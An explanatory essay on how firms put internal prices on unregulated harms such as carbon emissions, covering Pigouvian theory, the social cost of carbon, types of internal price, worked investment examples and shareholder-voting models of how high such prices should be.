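# Internal pricing of unregulated harms by firms, from carbon to catastrophic AI risk

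## How a firm puts a price on a harm

An internal carbon price is an amount of money per tonne of greenhouse gas that a company sets for itself and uses in its decisions or budgets. Some companies only include the price in their calculations when planning a new factory, while others charge it to their departments. Kwan, Amorim and colleagues, writing for the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, counted 1,753 companies in 56 countries that used an internal carbon price in 2024, 89% more than in 2021. Carbon is the harm that firms most commonly price this way, but the method is not specific to carbon. In principle, a firm could also price the water it draws from a dry river, and a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) could price the chance that one of its models causes mass death.

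Economists call such a harm an externality, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and aren't compensated. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Pigou compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to everybody. Smoke from factory chimneys damages buildings, dirties washing and makes people buy more artificial light, and the factory owner pays for none of it. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the farm next door. The buyer and seller can't settle this in a contract because the harm falls on a third party. Pigou proposed that the state restrain such activities, most obviously with a tax.

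A firm that faces no charge for pollution makes only the cuts that pay for themselves. If it must pay *t* dollars a tonne, it also makes every cut that costs less than *t* a tonne. A Pigouvian tax sets *t* equal to the damage from one more tonne, so the firm makes exactly those cuts that cost less than the harm they prevent. (Strictly, the damage should be measured at the level of pollution left after the tax, but for one firm and a global pollutant the difference is tiny.) This rule assumes competition. A monopolist already produces too little, and a tax shrinks its output further, so the best tax on a monopolist is somewhat below the damage. Desjardins and Sinclair-Desgagné, in *Internal Carbon Pricing in the Multidivisional Firm*, trace that result to work from 1969 onwards.

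A firm that charges itself for its pollution does voluntarily what Pigou thought the state would have to impose, because he did not expect goodwill to be enough. Some English landlords chose not to raise the rent on improvements that their tenants had paid for, though the law allowed it. Pigou wrote that such restraint "cannot always be assumed", and if it could, nobody would have needed laws to compensate tenants.

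### The social cost of carbon, and how much of it anyone pays

For carbon dioxide, the damage figure is called the social cost of carbon. It is the estimated money value of the worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne. EPA (2023), the US environmental regulator, says it should include lost harvests, illness, flooded property, disrupted energy systems, conflict, migration, and damage to ecosystems. The estimate adds up the harm in each future year and discounts it, so a dollar of damage counts for less the later it occurs. According to EPA's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024), no estimate covers all of these harms, because data and adequate models are lacking.

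The estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide depends heavily on the discount rate. The Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* gives the agency's final estimates in 2020 dollars. A tonne emitted in 2025 does $130 of damage at a discount rate of 2.5%, $210 at 2% and $360 at 1.5%.

The US government no longer endorses any of these estimates. *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that federal agencies had used such estimates since 2008. EPA published its last set on 2 December 2023. In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14154 disbanded the group that maintained the common federal figure. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025) then told agencies that the government would keep no uniform estimate and that they would need to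 put a money value on greenhouse gases in few cases, if any. It also told them not to convert emissions into dollars even where appeal courts require them to count the tonnes emitted.

Clark's reason was uncertainty about discount rates, future growth and even whether emissions are changing the climate at all. Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied in a news report by Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. Greenstone has the stronger argument. The estimates are uncertain, ranging from $130 to $360, but an agency that leaves the damage out of a cost-benefit analysis in effect values it at zero, which is harder to defend than any figure in that range.

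The retreat went further in February 2026, when Trump revoked the 2009 "endangerment finding". Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, describe the finding as the legal trigger for federal limits on greenhouse gases and expect court challenges to the repeal. A company can still use $210, but it can't cite a current official US figure as its reason.

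Governments elsewhere charge for some carbon emissions. The World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and permit-trading schemes, which together cover just over 29% of world emissions. The average price on those emissions is nearly $21 a tonne, a tenth of EPA's damage estimate for 2025.

Other counts give quite different figures. I4CE's *Global carbon accounts 2025* (2025), from a French climate-economics institute, puts coverage at only 6% after subtracting tax exemptions and the permits that governments hand out free. That figure measures who pays, but a firm that doesn't pay can still have a reason to cut emissions. A factory with free permits can usually sell the ones it doesn't need, so each tonne it emits leaves it with less to sell. Whether this incentive exists depends on how the permits are allocated. OECD's *Developments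 in carbon pricing in 2024 and 2025* (2025) describes how China brought cement, steel and aluminium into its national scheme and, for 2024, gave those plants free permits equal to whatever they had emitted, which left them nothing to gain from emitting less. From 2025 the allocation follows output benchmarks, which do reward cuts. Counting fuel duties as well raises coverage. OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates in 2023* (2025) found some charge on 44% of emissions across 79 countries, though only 4% faced €120 a tonne or more.

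### Five kinds of internal price

CDP, the organisation that collects most companies' climate disclosures, defines an internal carbon price as a money value that an organisation puts on emissions to guide its decisions. This definition covers at least five different practices.

| Type | Who pays | Where the money goes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow price | Nobody | No money moves | Investments and purchases still under comparison |
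| Implicit price | The firm, through the cuts whose cost it measures | Equipment and upgrades | Which further cuts look worth making |
| Internal fee | Business units, out of their budgets | Usually a central fund | Daily running as well as investment |
| Internal trading | Units that emit more than their allowances | Units that emit less | Daily running and investment, under a fixed total |
| Offset price | The firm, or the unit it bills | Outside sellers of credits | How many credits to buy, and any cut cheaper than a credit |

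The first type, the shadow price, shares its name with a different concept in economics, where the shadow price of a constraint is the value of relaxing it by one unit. If a factory may emit 50,000 tonnes and permission for one more would add $40 to its profit, the shadow price of the limit is $40. Economists calculate that number from the problem, whereas a corporate shadow price is a figure that managers choose and add to the cost of each option. It is probably popular because it needs no budget and nobody objects to it. Lyu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance*, found 1,525 shadow prices, 346 internal fees and 40 prices from internal trading among those that listed firms reported to CDP between 2014 and 2021. The weakness of a shadow price is that it creates no cash flow for anyone to check. Practitioners told Kwan and colleagues that their coworkers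 see it as "not real money", and a manager who runs an existing plant may never encounter it.

An implicit price is instead calculated from what a firm spends. If an upgrade costs $3m and avoids 100,000 tonnes over its life, the firm has paid $30 a tonne, whether or not anyone had that number in mind. Lyu and colleagues report that Anglian Water, an English utility, arrived at roughly £300 a tonne in a £2 billion investment programme. If a firm works out the cost of the last tonne it must cut to meet a target, it has found what economists call the shadow price of that target. The implicit price is therefore closer to the textbook meaning than what companies call a shadow price, though Kwan and colleagues note that companies often use the two terms interchangeably.

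Under an internal fee, business units pay the company for their emissions. The French bank Société Générale charged its units €10 a tonne from 2014 to 2021, and Microsoft runs a better-known scheme. Net Zero Climate's *Guidelines for setting a net zero aligned internal carbon price* (2025) calls this type a "real" internal price. The fee is a real cost to the unit, but for the company as a whole it is a transfer, and shareholders lose nothing until a unit changes what it does or the fund spends the proceeds. The fee's effect therefore depends largely on how the proceeds are spent. One consumer-goods company in Kwan and colleagues' account buys renewable-energy certificates centrally and bills its sites in proportion to their emissions, both direct (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). It then puts the proceeds into renewable projects.

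Internal trading works like a government permit scheme. Head office gives each unit allowances, and a unit that wants to emit more must buy them from one that emits less. BP built an early version in 1998. Ford exchanges allowances among its European plants, and the forestry company Stora Enso bases its internal trades on prices from the EU's permit market, the Emissions Trading System. Internal trading is expensive to administer. Firms reported 40 internal trading prices in eight years, which suggests that most consider the expense too high.

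An offset price is what the firm pays outsiders for credits, each certifying that someone elsewhere has avoided or absorbed a tonne of emissions. Royal Bank of Canada's offset price rose from C$0.44 a tonne in 2019 to C$10.49 in 2021, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the growing cost of high-quality credits. This is in one sense the most real of the five prices, because the money leaves the firm for good. It is also the least likely to change how the firm operates, because at C$0.44 a tonne almost any emissions cut inside the business costs more than a credit.

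### Two plants

A made-up investment decision shows what a shadow price does. A firm can build Plant A, which costs $100m and emits 100,000 tonnes a year, or Plant B, which costs $125m and emits 20,000 tonnes a year. The plants are otherwise identical, with the same output, running costs and 20-year life. The firm discounts future money at 8% a year.

Without a carbon price the firm builds A and keeps $25m. With one, B saves 80,000 tonnes' worth of carbon cost every year. A dollar a year for 20 years, discounted at 8%, is worth

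$$\frac{1-1.08^{-20}}{0.08}\approx 9.82$$

dollars today. So B's advantage is worth 80,000 × 9.82 × the price, and it covers the extra $25m once the price passes about $32 a tonne.

At $29, close to the median of the prices that Lyu and colleagues collected, A comes to $128.5m with its carbon cost and B to $130.7m, so the firm builds A. At $49, close to the mean, A comes to $148.1m and B to $134.6m, so it builds B. Two firms can therefore both announce an internal carbon price, apply it to every project, and build different plants. The firm using $29 builds the plant it would have built without a carbon price, as would a firm using any other price under $32.

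An outsider who knows only a firm's headline price can't tell which plant it would choose, because the discount rate matters as much as the price, and any planned rise in the price matters too. The firm would switch plants at $19 with a 2% discount rate, the rate behind EPA's $210, and at $42 with a 12% rate. Hyundai, according to Lyu and colleagues, assumes a straight-line rise from about $30 to about $100 by 2050. Over 20 years, a path like that is worth roughly the same as a flat $47.

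The firm that builds B at a shadow price of $49 has spent an extra $25m in cash. Avoiding $38.5m of carbon cost saves it no actual money unless a government later starts to charge for the emissions.

### Why a price and not an order

The argument for pricing a harm, rather than having head office tell each division how much to cut, is that a price achieves a given total cut at the lowest cost.

Suppose head office wants two divisions, X and Y, to cut emissions by 40,000 tonnes in total. In both, the first tonne costs almost nothing to avoid, but the cost of the next tonne rises by $1 for every thousand tonnes cut in X and by $3 in Y. If head office orders 20,000 tonnes from each, X spends $200,000 and Y spends $600,000. At that point X could avoid one more tonne for $20, while Y's last tonne cost $60, so shifting one tonne of cuts from Y to X would save $40. Further shifts would save money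 until the cost of the next tonne was the same in both divisions. If head office instead charges both divisions $30 for each tonne they emit, each cuts until the next tonne would cost more to avoid than the charge. X then cuts 30,000 tonnes and Y cuts 10,000, which achieves the same total for $600,000 instead of $800,000.

In general, if $C_i(a_i)$ is what division *i* spends to cut $a_i$ tonnes, the cheapest way to reach a fixed total satisfies

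$$C_1'(a_1)=C_2'(a_2)=\dots=\lambda$$

where each $C_i'$ is a marginal abatement cost, the cost of the next tonne cut. The common value λ is the economist's shadow price again: relax the target by one tonne and the firm saves λ, here $30.

Head office could have ordered cuts of 30,000 and 10,000 tonnes directly, but only if it knew both divisions' cost curves. It usually doesn't, and the divisions have reason to exaggerate their costs. With a price, each division uses its own knowledge. But head office can't be certain of the total, because it has to guess that $30 will yield 40,000 tonnes and adjust the price if it guessed wrong. Internal trading instead fixes the total and lets the price move.

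This works only if every unit actually faces the same price. Kwan and colleagues recommend that firms tailor the price to each unit, and mention an industrial company that plans to do so partly because its divisions have different abatement costs. By the arithmetic above, that is a mistake, because charging X $20 and Y $60 brings back the equal cuts and the $800,000 bill. Prices that differ by country make more sense if the firm is trying to predict what each government will charge. Firms presumably like tailored prices because they reduce conflict between units. A division pays the fee on every tonne it still emits, so if Y began with 50,000 tonnes, a single price of $30 a tonne would leave it paying $1.2m a year after its 10,000-tonne cut. Kwan and colleagues report that complaints of unfairness from high-emitting units are among the most common difficulties.

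### When one division sells to another

Many large firms already use internal prices for trade between their own divisions. When an engine plant supplies a car-assembly division, for example, the firm records the engines at a transfer price. *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Hirshleifer, 1956) worked out what that price should be. As Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarises the result, the firm does best with the market price of the part or, if no market exists, the supplying division's marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more. LibreTexts' *Transfer Pricing* explains that, without a market, the buying division may order too few engines if the price is too high, because it thinks they cost more than they do. If the price is too low, a supplier that controls its own volume makes fewer than the buyer wants.

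Carbon charges fit easily into transfer pricing, up to a point. If the engine plant pays $10 in carbon charges per engine, that $10 is part of its marginal cost, and the transfer price should rise by $10 so that the assembly division takes the charge into account.

Taxes spoil this. Desjardins and Sinclair-Desgagné model a supplier U and a seller D in different countries. Profit taxes are $s_U$ and $s_D$, and governments charge each division for carbon, at $T_U$ and $T_D$ per unit of product. Head office sets the transfer price to maximise total profit after tax, and the seller, a monopolist in its own market, then decides how many units to order. The carbon part of the best transfer price comes out (with the signs rearranged) as

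$$\frac{(1-s_U)\,T_U-(s_D-s_U)\,T_D}{2(1-s_U)-(1-s_D)}$$

With equal tax rates this reduces to $T_U$, which is Hirshleifer's rule with carbon added. If the supplier's country taxes profit at 10% and the seller's at 25%, with carbon charges of $10 in each, the carbon part drops to $7.14. If the supplier's country has no carbon charge, the carbon part becomes −$1.43, a negative internal carbon price. The firm earns lightly taxed profit on every unit the supplier ships, so when the seller's carbon charge discourages orders, head office lowers the transfer price to recover some of them. Desjardins and Sinclair-Desgagné consider it usual for the supplier's country to have the lower tax rate, and give the example of Renault, which makes Dacia cars in Romania and Morocco and sells them in France. At these tax rates, a carbon charge in either country still reduces emissions in both, but by about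 14% less than if the tax rates were equal.

They also find a negative price in the opposite case, where the supplier's tax rate is far higher than the seller's (above 62.5%, if the seller's is 25%). That result is wrong because the firm's profit in that range curves upward as the transfer price changes, so the formula gives the least profitable price instead of the most profitable one.

A firm can partly separate its internal carbon price from its tax bill by keeping two sets of transfer prices, one for the tax authorities and one for its managers. *Integrating Managerial and Tax Objectives in Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Melumad and Reichelstein, 2003) extends Hirshleifer's rule to firms that do this. The extended rule still depends on tax differences, so it is probably simpler to charge an internal carbon fee that is kept off the invoices between divisions.

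The model has a more basic limit for a firm that wants to charge itself, because every carbon charge in it comes from outside the firm, as a tax, a permit price or a figure agreed with a government. Where both charges are zero, the carbon part of the transfer price is also zero, and the firm has to choose its own number.

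## The case for firms charging themselves

A firm that no government charges for a harm can set any internal price on it, including zero, and the price that makes sense depends on why the firm wants one. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) distinguishes three motives for doing more than the law requires. Managers may expect good behaviour to raise profit in the long run. Investors, customers or workers may want the company to do good on their behalf and give up some money for it. Managers may also spend the company's money on causes they favour.

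Only people who knowingly accept less money give a firm a reason to price a harm because of the damage it does. A manager who expects restraint to be profitable considers the damage only as far as it affects forecast profit. A manager who pursues a favourite cause is spending other people's money, as Milton Friedman complained in 1970.

The best-developed version of the argument rests on what shareholders want. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept Friedman's premise that managers work for the owners but deny that owners want only money. People who buy electric cars or free-range chicken already pay to spare others some harm. Hart and Zingales ask why a woman who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution wouldn't want a company she partly owns to do the same.

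### The price a single owner would want

Suppose one person owns a whole firm that would emit *E* tonnes if it made no effort. Cutting *a* tonnes costs *C(a)*, and each tonne does *d* dollars of damage to other people. The owner gives their losses a weight λ between 0 (she doesn't care) and 1 (she cares as much as about her own money). She therefore wants the firm to minimise

$$C(a)+\lambda d\,(E-a)$$

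which means cutting until the next tonne costs λ*d*. A manager can carry out her wishes by charging the firm an internal price of λ*d* a tonne. At λ = 1 that is the full Pigouvian price. At λ = 0.1, with EPA's central estimate of $210 for *d*, it is $21, and the firm in the earlier example, which switches plants at about $32, still builds the dirtier Plant A. Its owner needs a λ above 0.15 to choose Plant B.

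If a government already taxes the harm at *t* a tonne, then by the same reasoning the extra internal charge falls to λ(*d* − *t*), because the tax money goes to other people and offsets part of their loss. The extra charge is zero under a full Pigouvian tax, where *t* = *d*.

Hart and Zingales derive the same rule from a choice between a clean and a dirty action. The owner chooses the clean action if the profit she gives up is less than λ times the total damage avoided. In their example, the dirty action earns $150 and does $60 of damage, while the clean one earns $100 and does none, so she chooses the clean one only if λ exceeds 5/6. They treat the damage as a lump sum, and turning it into a price per tonne is a small extension.

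The *d* in the formula must count only the damage that the firm's restraint prevents. If rivals take over 40% of the activity the firm gives up, *d* falls from $210 to $126, and the owner with λ = 0.1 wants a price of $12.60. Hart and Zingales consider a harder case, in which a clean firm loses its whole market to a dirtier competitor. They ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and leave the question open.

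### What changes when many owners vote

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, work out what happens when a firm has many owners and they vote on whether it should clean up. Take a shareholder with a share *s* of the firm, and a cut that costs *c* a tonne. She loses *sc*. The other owners lose (1 − *s*)*c*, and the people whom the pollution would have hurt gain *d*. If she gives everyone else's gains and losses the weight λ, she votes for the cut when

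$$-sc+\lambda\,[\,d-(1-s)c\,]>0$$

or, rearranged, when

$$c<\frac{\lambda d}{s+\lambda(1-s)}$$

Her internal price is the right-hand side, the most she would have the firm pay to avoid a tonne. For a sole owner (*s* = 1), this price is λ*d*, as before. It rises towards the full damage, *d*, as *s* shrinks towards zero, for any λ above zero.

| Owner's share | Price wanted at λ = 0.1 | Price wanted at λ = 0.01 |
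|---|---|---|
| 100% | $21 | $2 |
| 10% | $111 | $19 |
| 1% | $193 | $106 |
| 0.01% | $210 | $208 |

A shareholder with a tiny stake loses almost nothing herself, so her vote is almost entirely a choice between the interests of the pollution's victims and those of her fellow owners. Even if she cares only slightly about both groups, she will compare *d* with *c*.

Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, illustrate how owners with smaller stakes can be more willing to prevent harm, with the example of antibiotics in the chickens that the retailer Costco sells. They suppose that raising the chickens without the drugs costs the company 120 and spares the public 180 in harm from resistant bacteria. If the company has three equal owners, each loses 40 and votes to stop using the drugs only if λ, the weight she gives to other people's gains and losses relative to her own, exceeds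 0.4. If it has a hundred equal owners, each loses 1.2 and a λ of 0.02 is enough.

A real decision gives a more extreme result. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have burned its toxic PFOA waste for $19m. It released the waste into the Ohio River instead, causing damage that Broccardo and colleagues put at $350m. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8m, and they would have favoured it only with a λ above roughly 0.011. This example is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that the family took part in the decision. Incineration would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market 19 cents, so she would have voted for it with a λ above about 6 in 10 billion. The paper gives a threshold a hundred times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

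The 2017 paper also has small shareholders voting, but its answer is λ*d* regardless of how much of the firm they own. This is because it assumes that a shareholder with 1% of the firm feels responsible for only 1% of the damage. Her share multiplies both the profit she loses and the damage she cares about, so it cancels out. Hart and Zingales explain in a footnote that without this assumption, the social term would overwhelm the profit term for a small shareholder. Five years later, in a paper with Broccardo, they drop the assumption as "ad hoc", and this effect becomes their main result.

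The gap between $21 and $210 comes from different assumptions about what a small owner feels responsible for. The later assumption fits better with how both papers describe voting. Each shareholder votes as if her vote decided the outcome, and a deciding vote determines whether all of the damage happens. But this assumption depends heavily on λ staying constant as the harm grows, and Broccardo and colleagues cite experimental evidence that it may not. If an investor would give up the same 19 cents to prevent $350 of damage as to prevent $350m, the size of the total harm no longer determines how she votes. It seems safer to treat λ*d* and *d* as the two ends of a range.

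Voters can also choose a price above or below the Pigouvian one. Someone who counts the harm to victims but ignores the cost to fellow shareholders would accept any cost below λ*d*/*s*, which for a 1% owner with λ = 0.1 is $2,100 a tonne, ten times the damage. Broccardo and colleagues link this to activists who buy a few shares just to get an issue onto the ballot. An investor who votes on every firm in her portfolio at once may choose too low a price, because her losses add up and each further dollar lost hurts her more.

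### Selling the shares instead

An investor who dislikes a firm's pollution can sell, but in the same model this has much less effect. Other investors buy the shares, and if a tenth of investors refuse to hold dirty firms, share prices fall by only a tenth of the cost of cleaning up. If every firm faced DuPont's figures, nobody would sell unless some investors had a λ above 0.04. Where most owners care only about money, however, a vote fails, while a committed minority can still push some firms to clean up by selling.

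A takeover can turn a firm dirty even after its owners have voted to keep it clean. Suppose the firm is worth $100 clean and would be worth $150 dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and says that anyone who holds out will get $110. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision won't change the outcome, so she sells, and the firm turns dirty even if most of its owners would have voted against that. Nobody profits from the opposite deal, buying a dirty firm for $150 and cleaning it up so that it is worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They think it is weaker than it used to be in the United States, where takeover defences now force most bidders to win a vote.

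Some evidence suggests that public companies have drifted. The 2022 paper cites Shive and Forster's finding that privately held companies curb pollution more than listed ones. The voting formula on its own predicts the reverse, because concentrated owners should want a lower price than dispersed ones. The most likely explanation is that dispersed owners almost never get a binding vote on pollution.

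### When the firm should act and not its owners

Even an owner who cares about a harm may prefer the firm to maximise profit and pay her a dividend, which she can spend on repairing the damage. The case for an internal price therefore also requires that the firm can avoid the harm more cheaply than its owners could repair it. If repair costs *r* a tonne, the firm shouldn't spend more than *r* on avoiding one, however large *d* is.

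DuPont met the condition because it could have destroyed the PFOA for $19m before release, while its shareholders had no practical way to remove the chemical from the river afterwards. A company that gives money to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity, doesn't meet it, because shareholders can donate the money themselves.

Carbon dioxide is less clear-cut, because a shareholder can buy offset credits. If a credit at the C$10.49 price that Royal Bank of Canada used in 2021 really removed a tonne, and enough credits were for sale, no firm would have a good reason to pay $50 to avoid emitting a tonne. A high internal carbon price is justified only if cheap credits don't remove the carbon they certify, or would run out if every shareholder wanted them. Hart and Zingales make the second point more generally, saying that Friedman's argument requires a repair project that owners can scale up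 to match the damage.

The condition is also a little too strict. An owner who repairs damage alone bears the full cost, so with λ = 0.1 she spends at most $21 a tonne. A vote makes every shareholder contribute, so it can support spending up to $210 a tonne even where the firm has no cost advantage. In the 2022 paper Hart and Zingales accept that this could justify corporate charity too. They answer that a founder does at least as well by setting up a separate foundation, because investors pay more for shares in a company that can't give its money away. That may be right for a company about to go public, but it doesn't much help the shareholders of one that went public decades ago.

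### Owners who disagree

Majority voting can make the owners worse off as a group. In the three-owner Costco example, suppose two owners have a λ of 0.5 and the third cares only about money. The two vote to drop the antibiotics, and each gains 10 by her own valuation. The third loses 40, which is more than the other two could repay and still gain. With a hundred owners this problem nearly disappears, because each selfish owner loses only 1.2.

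Dispersed ownership doesn't help when shareholders disagree about the harm itself. If an emissions cut costs $200 a tonne, an investor who accepts EPA's estimate of the harm at a 2.5% discount rate ($130) will vote against the cut, and one who accepts the estimate at 1.5% ($360) will vote for it, however much both care about other people. Hart and Zingales give the example of an abortion pill, which some shareholders would consider a large benefit and others a large harm.

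Their main reply is that no option is neutral, because cleaning up burdens shareholders who want profit and polluting burdens those who don't want to pollute. This answers the complaint that a costly internal price is uniquely unfair to a minority, but it doesn't show that a vote will go well. In 2017 they conceded that maximising market value might be the best available rule if owners' social preferences differ enough, though they wanted evidence before accepting this.

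*Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2024) models a firm whose shareholders disagree and can trade shares before they vote. It finds that easier trading can reduce shareholders' welfare because it lets those with extreme views gain more weight in the vote. In some cases, leaving the decision to the board works better.

### Funds that vote for other people

Most investors own shares through funds, and the funds vote those shares. Hart and Zingales read the governance guidelines of the five largest US fund families for their 2022 paper. Four families promised to pursue economic or shareholder value, and only Fidelity referred to shareholders' interests without that qualification. US pension law also favors financial goals, since the Supreme Court has read the "benefits" that a retirement plan owes its members as financial ones.

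They suggest three remedies. A fund can pass votes through to its investors, poll them, or announce a voting policy in advance and let investors choose. For the third, they imagine a "light green" index fund that backs any proposal cutting carbon dioxide for up to $100 a tonne, and a "dark green" one that goes up to $200. Each limit is an internal carbon price that the fund sets for every company it owns. Offering different prices seems to conflict with the voting result, because if small investors who care at all want the price to equal the full damage, they should all pick the same fund. A menu of prices makes sense only if investors disagree about the damage, or if they feel responsible for just their own share of it, as the 2017 paper assumed.

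Passing votes through could also backfire. *Voting on Public Goods* (Döttling, Levit and colleagues, 2026) points out that shareholder votes are weighted by wealth, so the holder of the median share may want something different from the median citizen. A fund that votes as one block gives its small investors some collective influence, which they lose when votes are passed through. In the paper's model, citizens who think companies are doing too much respond by voting for weaker public policy. If public policy works perfectly, this response cancels the shareholders' effort completely. If policy works badly, which is the situation Hart and Zingales have in mind, the response cancels only part of the effort, and the rest can leave citizens better off, provided that shareholders' preferences aren't too far from those of citizens.

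Some investors appear willing to give up returns for social good. Broccardo and colleagues cite field experiments, by Riedl and Smeets and by Bauer, Ruof and Smeets, in which people preferred socially responsible investments even when those offered lower expected returns. They also cite work by Barber, Morse and Yasuda on the lower returns of impact funds, which aim at social good as well as profit. These studies make a λ above zero plausible for many investors, but they don't establish that a majority of any company's shareholders would accept a particular price per tonne.

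The voting record looks much worse for the theory than it did when they wrote. They reported that 20% of environmental and social proposals at US companies won a majority in the first half of 2021, up from 3% in 2016. For environmental proposals alone, Mondaq's *No Environmental Shareholder Resolutions Passed During 2025 Proxy Season* (2025) reports that 14 passed in 2022, two in 2024 and none in 2025. None passed in the first half of 2026 either. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) counts 41 that went to a vote, with average support of 12%, compared with 10% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Proposals for new oversight of artificial intelligence, or for broad policies on its responsible use, generally got between 0% and 4% support.

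Other counts put average support for environmental proposals slightly higher, at 16% in Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) and 16.5% in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found one climate proposal that received 47% support. Morningstar (2026) concludes that support has stopped falling, although the number of environmental and social proposals put to a vote fell by 39% to 147.

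Hart and Zingales could reply that these votes don't test their argument. US shareholder proposals are advisory, and many ask for a report, so a shareholder can vote no because she thinks the report is useless. But their own evidence has a similar weakness. In 2021, 81% of DuPont's shareholders asked the company to disclose its plastic pollution. Disclosure costs little, so the vote doesn't show that any of them would give up profit to reduce the plastic.

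They also blame the rules that let companies keep moral questions off the ballot. The 2026 figures give that explanation less support. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore report that companies sought to exclude 26% of proposals, down from 42% the year before, yet support for environmental proposals rose by only two points. They also report that large fund managers now put more weight on whether an issue affects a company's finances. A fund that votes this way will back an internal carbon price if it expects the company to benefit financially. In effect, it sets λ to zero for everyone whose money it manages, whatever those people would have chosen themselves.

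## How firms set the price, and the case that it forecasts future law

A firm whose owners care only about money can still have a reason to price carbon, because a government may charge for it later. A cement kiln built today will run for decades. If a carbon tax begins in year six, the firm will pay it on every tonne the kiln emits from then on, and it will be too late to build a cleaner kiln instead. On this view, an internal carbon price is a forecast, much like an assumed oil price, and the damage from the carbon affects the price only if it leads lawmakers to act.

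WBCSD, the business council that published Kwan and colleagues' count, compares the choice of whether to price carbon internally to a financial trade. A company that ignores carbon is making a "speculative short bet" that charges will stay close to zero, and a company that uses an internal price is betting that they won't. But a firm can also take a neutral position by using the charge it expects, and setting a price above that is as much a bet as setting it at zero.

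### What a possible charge is worth today

Suppose a firm sees a 40% chance that a government will charge $50 a tonne from year six of a 20-year project, and expects no charge before then. The expected charge is $20 a tonne in each of the last 15 years. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, a dollar a year for 20 years is worth $9.82 today, and a dollar a year for the first five is worth $3.99. The level price, meaning the constant price over all 20 years that costs the same in today's money, is

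$$0.4\times 50\times\frac{9.82-3.99}{9.82}\approx 12$$

dollars a tonne. That is less than 6% of EPA's central damage estimate of $210. At $12 the firm builds Plant A, the dirtier plant in the earlier example, because Plant B becomes cheaper only at about $32.

| Chance of a charge | Charge per tonne | First year charged | Level price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | 6 | $3 |
| 40% | $50 | 11 | $6 |
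| 40% | $50 | 6 | $12 |
| 100% | $50 | 6 | $30 |
| 40% | $210 | 6 | $50 |

Even a firm that is certain of a $50 charge from year six should build A. A firm that sees a 40% chance of a charge should choose B only if it expects the charge to be about $134 or more.

The right forecast also depends on how long the asset lasts. A firm will never pay the charge on a van it scraps after five years, so the van's level price is zero, while the level price for a 40-year plant should be about $13. WBCSD advises firms to use a rising price for investments that last seven to ten years or more, because today's charge understates what firms will pay on them. A single company-wide price is therefore a poor forecast for most of a firm's assets, although it is the cheapest way to reach a given total cut.

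Twelve dollars may be too high, because a firm can respond when the law takes effect. The $50 charge would cost Plant A $4m a year more than Plant B. If the firm could convert A into B at the end of year five for $20m, it would do that instead of paying, and the level price would fall to about $7. But a firm that couldn't survive a large carbon bill might reasonably plan for a worse outcome than the average.

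### How many firms use a price

CDP's counts of companies with an internal carbon price have grown quickly, but they often include companies that only plan to use one. Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability, reported an almost tenfold rise, from 150 companies in 2014 to more than 1,300. The second figure included companies that planned to adopt a price within two years. Bento, Gianfrate and Aldy, in *National Climate Policies and Corporate Internal Carbon Pricing*, put the number already using one in 2017 at over 600, so the rise in actual use was closer to fourfold.

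The most quoted figure, that nearly half of the world's 500 largest companies use an internal carbon price, also appears to be an old count that included companies only planning to use one. CDP's *Nearly Half of World's Biggest Companies Factoring Cost of Carbon into Business* (2021) counted more than 2,000 companies, out of 5,952 surveyed in 2020, that used a price or planned to, including 226 of the 500 largest. Four years later, Net Zero Climate wrote that nearly half of the 500 largest "have integrated" internal pricing, and named the same three examples as CDP (Microsoft, Ørsted and Mitsubishi Corporation). Semafor's *More companies put their own price on carbon emissions* (2025) repeated the claim as current.

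The yearly counts of actual users are more reliable. Net Zero Climate gives 927 for 2021, 1,203 for 2022, 1,394 for 2023 and 1,753 for 2024. Kwan and colleagues put the last figure at only 14% of the companies that report to CDP. Use is much more common in some industries. In 2020, CDP found that 56% of power companies had a price and another 15% planned one.

Far fewer companies charge their own departments for emissions. Trellis' *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees* reports that fewer than 600 told CDP they levied a fee in 2024, at most about a third of all companies using an internal carbon price. If the price is meant to forecast future law, this isn't a failing, because a firm that only wants to avoid building the wrong plant needs an accurate price in its calculations but doesn't need to bill its departments.

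### How high the prices are

The median internal carbon price in CDP's data for 2020 was $25 a tonne. By 2024 it had reached $49, according to Kwan and colleagues, and a quarter of companies used a price below $20. The share of companies using a price above $130 rose from 11% to 15% in a year.

The study by Lyu and colleagues is the best source on individual prices. It covers 2,024 listed firms between 2014 and 2021, of which 697 used an internal price at some point. Their median price was $29, but a small group of firms with very high prices raised the mean to $49. The mean matches the 2024 median only by coincidence. The gap between mean and median is widest for implicit prices and internal fees.

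| Type | Median price per tonne | Mean price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow price | $33 | $46 |
| Implicit price | $27 | $63 |
| Internal trading | $21 | $25 |
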